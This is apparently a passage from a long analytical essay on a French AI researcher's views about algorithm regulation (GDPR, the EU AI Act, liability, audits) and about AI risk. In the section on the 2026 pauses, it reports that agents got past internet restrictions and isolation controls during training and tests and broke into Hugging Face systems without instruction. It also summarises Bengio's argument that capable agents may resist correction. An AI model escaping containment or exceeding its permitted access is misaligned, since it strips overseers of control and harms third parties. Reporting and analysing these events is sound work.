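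That decision restricts a kind of algorithm, which Jean says the law cannot do, though the restriction applies only to a particular use. An authority can still use a learned model if it trains the model once, approves it and stops it changing, because the model then does not revise its own rules. The authority must still be able to explain the model. *Ethique et responsabilité des algorithmes publics*, a 2019 report from ENA, the school that trained France's senior officials, found that administrations had yet to adopt the new rules in their work.

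The GDPR covers companies as well. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a significant decision about them is fully automated. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that she could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must show the material to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

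The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed with different data. In the earlier loan example, the second applicant had a default probability of about 25%. Without the missed payment it would have been 13%, still above the bank's limit of 12%. With a second year in the job as well, it would have been 11.9%, and the bank would have granted the loan. This information is more useful to the applicant than the partial control over the model's logic that Jean asks developers to achieve.

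The EU's AI Act comes closer to Jean's programme because it sorts AI systems by risk and places duties on those who build and deploy them. Most of the relevant duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), lists 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk deadlines but left the duties on risk management, data governance and human oversight unchanged.

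| Rule | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| French limit on self-revising algorithms | In force since 2018 |
| GDPR right to an explanation | In force |
| AI Act: banned practices | In force since February 2025 |
| AI Act: duty to disclose that people are dealing with AI | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act: stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring and recruitment | From 2 December 2027 |
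| AI Act: high-risk AI in products under other EU safety laws | From August 2028 |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | For products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |

The AI Act also includes a right to an explanation of decisions that rely on high-risk systems, but a refused borrower probably cannot use it until the rules for those systems apply. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the original Act asked too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment mostly gave Brussels more time. Jean would instead object that the testing she called for in 2021 is still not compulsory for a bank's credit model. One ban already in force matches her view of the courts, as it prohibits using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits.

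In the hospital case, the Act would divide the duties between the company and the hospital. But *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) explains that a deployer takes on the developer's obligations if it substantially modifies a system or repurposes it for a high-risk use. Whether raising the alert level counts as a substantial modification would depend on what the company had provided for.

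Compensation is a separate matter. *Responsabilité des dommages créés par l'IA* (Wery, 2022) describes the new liability rules for products and for AI that the European Commission proposed on 28 September 2022. The EU adopted the product rules in 2024, and the Commission withdrew the AI-specific proposal in 2025. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, software is a product, and its manufacturer must compensate people injured by a defect, even if the manufacturer was not negligent. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

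If the company put its model on the market after 9 December, the patient could claim full compensation from it even though the doctor also made a mistake, because a third party's error does not reduce what the manufacturer owes her. The directive supplies the rule that Jean's argument lacks, but only for injury, damage to property and loss of data. It does not cover a refused loan or discrimination as such. National law still governs negligence claims against the doctor or the hospital.

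### Audits in place of rules

Most of these duties depend on someone checking the system. Guillaud, who fears that audits will become the only form of regulation, cites two cases from *Auditing AI* (2026), a book by eleven researchers. One is Sabre, American Airlines' reservation system, which listed the airline's own flights first. Competitors demanded an audit, and the American authorities eventually banned the practice and required the ranking method to be made public.

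The other case went more slowly. In 2016 ProPublica revealed that Facebook let advertisers exclude people by race. Facebook repeatedly declared the problem solved, but new audits kept finding discrimination. In 2022 the company settled with the American government for about $115,000, removed the feature and accepted regular independent audits. The book presents such cases as evidence that auditing has democratic value. Guillaud replies that audits are difficult, take years and lead to little punishment for the companies caught, although he knows of nothing better.

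Since 2023, employers in New York City who use automated hiring tools have had to commission an annual bias audit and publish the results, but the law does not set a level of bias at which they must stop using the tool. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found audit reports from only 18. Employers could decide for themselves whether the law covered their tools, so a missing report did not prove a breach. A medicines regulator, to use Jean's comparison, can keep a drug off the market if it fails its trials, but the New York law includes no such power.

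## How dangerous she thinks AI is

Jean thinks AI already does harm, but that people should distrust anyone who says it will wipe out humanity. In the January 2026 interview with BNP Paribas Personal Finance, she calls both that forecast and the idea that AI causes all of society's ills unwarranted extrapolations. She has held roughly this position since 2019, though her list of harms has grown and she now blames different people for the public's fear.

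### Benefits and present harms

Most of the benefits she cites are medical. She told de Maupeou in 2021 that algorithms detect tumours, carry out biological analyses and manage hospital logistics. In 2026 she said the "ultimate dream" of her own work on breast cancer was to catch the disease so early that it became a simple chronic illness, though she gave no trial results. She also told de Maupeou that she understood people's fear of AI but was saddened by it because it seemed so far from the tools she builds.

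In the same conversation she named addiction and the manipulation of opinion as known risks alongside bias, and said she refuses to work on autonomous weapons. In 2026 she added the effect of social networks on how people treat one another. Drawing on the American researcher danah boyd, she says people in a public place watch each other and so tend to behave politely. Online, few people notice what someone writes on another person's page, and users become more aggressive. Jean suspects they carry this impatience into the rest of their lives. She also says people mix less across class, religion and ethnic origin on social networks and dating apps than elsewhere, but she gives no figures.

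She also worries about the energy and raw materials that AI consumes. She would match the model to the problem, since recognising a dog in a photograph may not justify as much computing power as finding disease on a brain scan.

### What changed between 2019 and 2026

In her first book, Jean blamed fear of AI mainly on fiction and ignorance. Mistreanu quotes her as saying that people who hear of a machine learning by itself think too quickly of *Terminator*, and that a lack of understanding causes the public's fear and suspicion of the big AI companies. Jean also blamed the members of the US Congress who questioned Mark Zuckerberg, because they seemed to her technologically incompetent, and Zuckerberg himself, because he seemed unable to explain his own company to outsiders.

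By April 2022 she was treating fear of algorithms as more reasonable. She told The Agility Effect that algorithms frighten people because they are intangible and everywhere, and because they play a part in diagnoses, credit and the choice of a partner. She added that there had been several discrimination scandals, which the media and politicians sometimes misconstrue. In her March 2023 episode of FrancoFiles, she again discussed both common misconceptions and potentially life-saving uses.

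In 2026 she criticized living speakers, warning against people with an "apocalyptic", "long-termist" vision. She said they describe the world in 50 or 100 years and always imagine the worst because it gets them more attention. Philosophers use "longtermism" for the view that improving the far future is a moral priority, but Jean seems to mean making predictions about the distant future. Someone can fear an AI disaster within five years without being a longtermist in either sense.

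Jean prefers experts who are willing to say "I don't know". She argues that nobody can know how AI will affect work in 30 years, because nobody knows which technologies will appear next year and because the outcome depends on what states and companies decide. This is a good argument against confident predictions, including predictions that there will be no catastrophe. In her medical work, Jean responds to dangers that nobody can yet see by looking for them early.

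She made one forecast of her own, saying she would not be surprised if the cost and energy demands of large models brought progress to a plateau. Progress did not plateau in 2026, though the constraint is real. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan in September because it was short of computing capacity. The shortage came from heavy use of GPT-6 Astra, a major advance on earlier models.

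According to Syntec Numérique, her first book held that "strong" AI, with consciousness, feelings and emotions, would never really exist. In 2026 she argued instead that the term "artificial intelligence" has come to suggest far more than a statistical model has. The scientists who proposed it as a field in 1955 had in mind the analytical ability that IQ tests measure, but psychologists later broadened the idea of intelligence to include emotional, creative and practical intelligence.

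Jean has made no known statement about superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field) or about the open letter of March 2023 that asked for a six-month halt to work on more powerful models (Kahn, 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*). In 2021 she opposed slowing innovation so that the law could catch up, but we can't infer from this what she would think of a pause after a safety failure.

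### Why a neutral tool can still escape control

Jean's best-known line is that algorithms are "neither good nor bad, they are what we make them". Readers can easily take this to mean that a tool has no moral character, that the harm it does comes from human choices, and that people will remain able to control it.

The last claim does not follow from the other two. A forest fire has no moral character, and a careless camper may be entirely to blame for it, yet it can burn for weeks despite everything the fire brigade does. Whether people can control an AI system depends on what it can do, what it has access to, and whether its operators notice a problem in time to stop it.

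Jean comes close to stating the claim about control outright. She wrote in 2019 that an algorithm "has no autonomy", and de Maupeou reports her as saying that understanding algorithms is the best way to avoid being dominated by the machine. This may hold for a person scrolling through a social network, who can put the phone down, but it is much less obvious for a program that acts by itself.

Even the first half of her line needs a qualification. The historian Melvin Kranzberg said in the 1980s that technology is neither good nor bad, but that it isn't neutral either. La Grande Conversation (2026), a French discussion that takes up his remark, cites MIT research on the "cognitive debt" of people who delegate their writing to ChatGPT and come to depend on it. Nobody there intends harm. Jean's own account of Instagram, where ranking by popularity leads ordinary users to display themselves,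 fits Kranzberg's version better than hers.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models on 20 September 2026. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), it did so because an agent, a model that carries out tasks by taking actions on a computer, had got around the company's internet restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that this was the second pause in three months. Work resumed on 1 October.

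A more serious breach had also occurred during internal cybersecurity tests for which OpenAI had reduced the safeguards. Its models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that nobody had instructed the agents to target Hugging Face.

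OpenAI built the agents, designed the barriers and chose to weaken some of them for a test, so Jean is right that people must answer for the result. But her 2019 claim that an algorithm only ever does what people programmed it to do is of little help here, because the agents crossed a limit that the people in charge had set, and they didn't need to be conscious to do it.

OpenAI did stop the work and restart it, so its loss of control was partial and temporary. The company has since tightened its defences. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes frontier training without live internet access and a central system that can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. On this account, engineers have to build and test their means of control. During the pause, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should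 have to document their safety evidence before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful actions. It conceded that such evidence would be hard to make as rigorous as in aviation, because each new level of capability brings unforeseen complexity.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (how far a model's behaviour matches what its makers intend). He said no incident had prompted the decision. The delay is evidence of how seriously one developer takes the risk, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had lost control of anything.

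Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, but told an audience in Paris that June that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree" to it (Fortune, 2023). Companies did pause in 2026, but only briefly and each on its own. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had raised the idea of a joint pause with rival laboratories in September, though Siddiqui thought agreement would be difficult.

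### Bengio's concern and the charge of distraction

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning, also signed the 2023 letter. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues argue that AI becomes dangerous when it combines great ability with agency, the capacity to pursue goals by acting in the world. Training rewards behaviour that looks successful, so an agent may acquire a goal slightly different from the one its makers intended. Almost any goal is easier to reach if the agent keeps running, gains resources and prevents people from interfering. A capable enough agent could therefore resist correction even if it had no malice or feelings.

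Bengio proposes a "Scientist AI" as an alternative, which would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. Jean's mammogram models are much closer to this than to an agent, since they take in an image, return an estimate and stop. That may be why the public's fear seems so remote to her. It also limits what we can learn from her experience about systems that act for hours on their own.

Experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, defines "loss of control" as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, and records wide disagreement about its likelihood. OpenAI's incidents don't meet that definition because the company regained control. They do show that agents can get past barriers in pursuit of a task without being told to, which is one step in Bengio's argument.

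Many critics answer that such scenarios draw attention away from people who are being harmed now. An article in La Vie des idées (2025) treats superintelligence as a mythology that appears in the 2023 letter. The Sorbonne professor and computer scientist Laurence Devillers dismisses the subject in DirectIndustry's *The Talk About Superintelligence Is Just Big Tech Marketing* (2025), saying that today's systems can do extraordinary things but are "not intelligent at all". Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors, all critics of large language models, replied to the letter in 2023 that the harms of AI are already present and result from what people and corporations do. Their argument is close to Jean's warning against treating a program as something that could bear responsibility.

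Extreme concern can also do moral harm, because someone who believes that everyone's survival is at stake may tolerate a great deal of present injustice. Le Grand Continent reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy wants humanity never to build superintelligence and would cooperate with China to prevent it, even if this meant accepting the Communist Party's control over the Chinese population.

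The evidence that people get distracted is weaker. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the idea in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025 as *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*. Reading about existential risk made participants worry more about catastrophe, but no less about harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments could not measure how legislators divide their time, where distraction might matter more. The break-in at Hugging Face was also an immediate harm with an identifiable culprit, since one company's models had damaged another company's security.

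### What public education can change

Jean's remedy for fear of AI is to teach everyone the basics of how algorithms work. She gives her listeners two tests, which are useful for judging sales pitches as well as prophecies about AI. The first is to avoid any term, such as "artificial intelligence", that you can't explain to a neighbour. The second is to try restating what a speaker has told you. If you can't, the speaker has asserted it without explaining it.

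However, understanding does not always calm people. Guillaud (2026), in *IA : un conflit de classe*, observes that enthusiasm for AI comes almost entirely from the highest occupational classes and opposition from other groups, though he relies on his own encounters and admits that his view can be a little binary. Still, an employee who expects her manager to replace her with software may understand the situation perfectly well. Nor does ignorance explain Bengio's alarm or the warnings from former AI researchers that Siddiqui mentions.

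What knowledge can achieve also depends on the risk.

| Risk | What an informed person can do | What depends on developers or states |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy on social networks | Post less, check the settings | Limits on the data companies collect |
| A feed that repeats the user's opinions | Look for other sources | The ranking method and the business model |
| Misplaced trust in a chatbot | Check its answers | Honest claims about what it can do |
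| A biased loan model | Ask for an explanation, contest a refusal | Testing before use, penalties |
| An agent that breaks out during training | Vote or campaign for stricter rules | Containment, monitoring, the power to halt training |

When de Maupeou suggested that the challenge was political rather than individual, Jean defended the value of basic knowledge but complained that most large technology companies do too little to explain their tools. By 2026 she was more direct, calling it obvious that individual efforts cannot have a real effect worldwide unless states also act.

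Even specialists studying the most advanced models depend on what the developer lets them see. Altman said OpenAI would give outside safety researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot programme much more restrictive.
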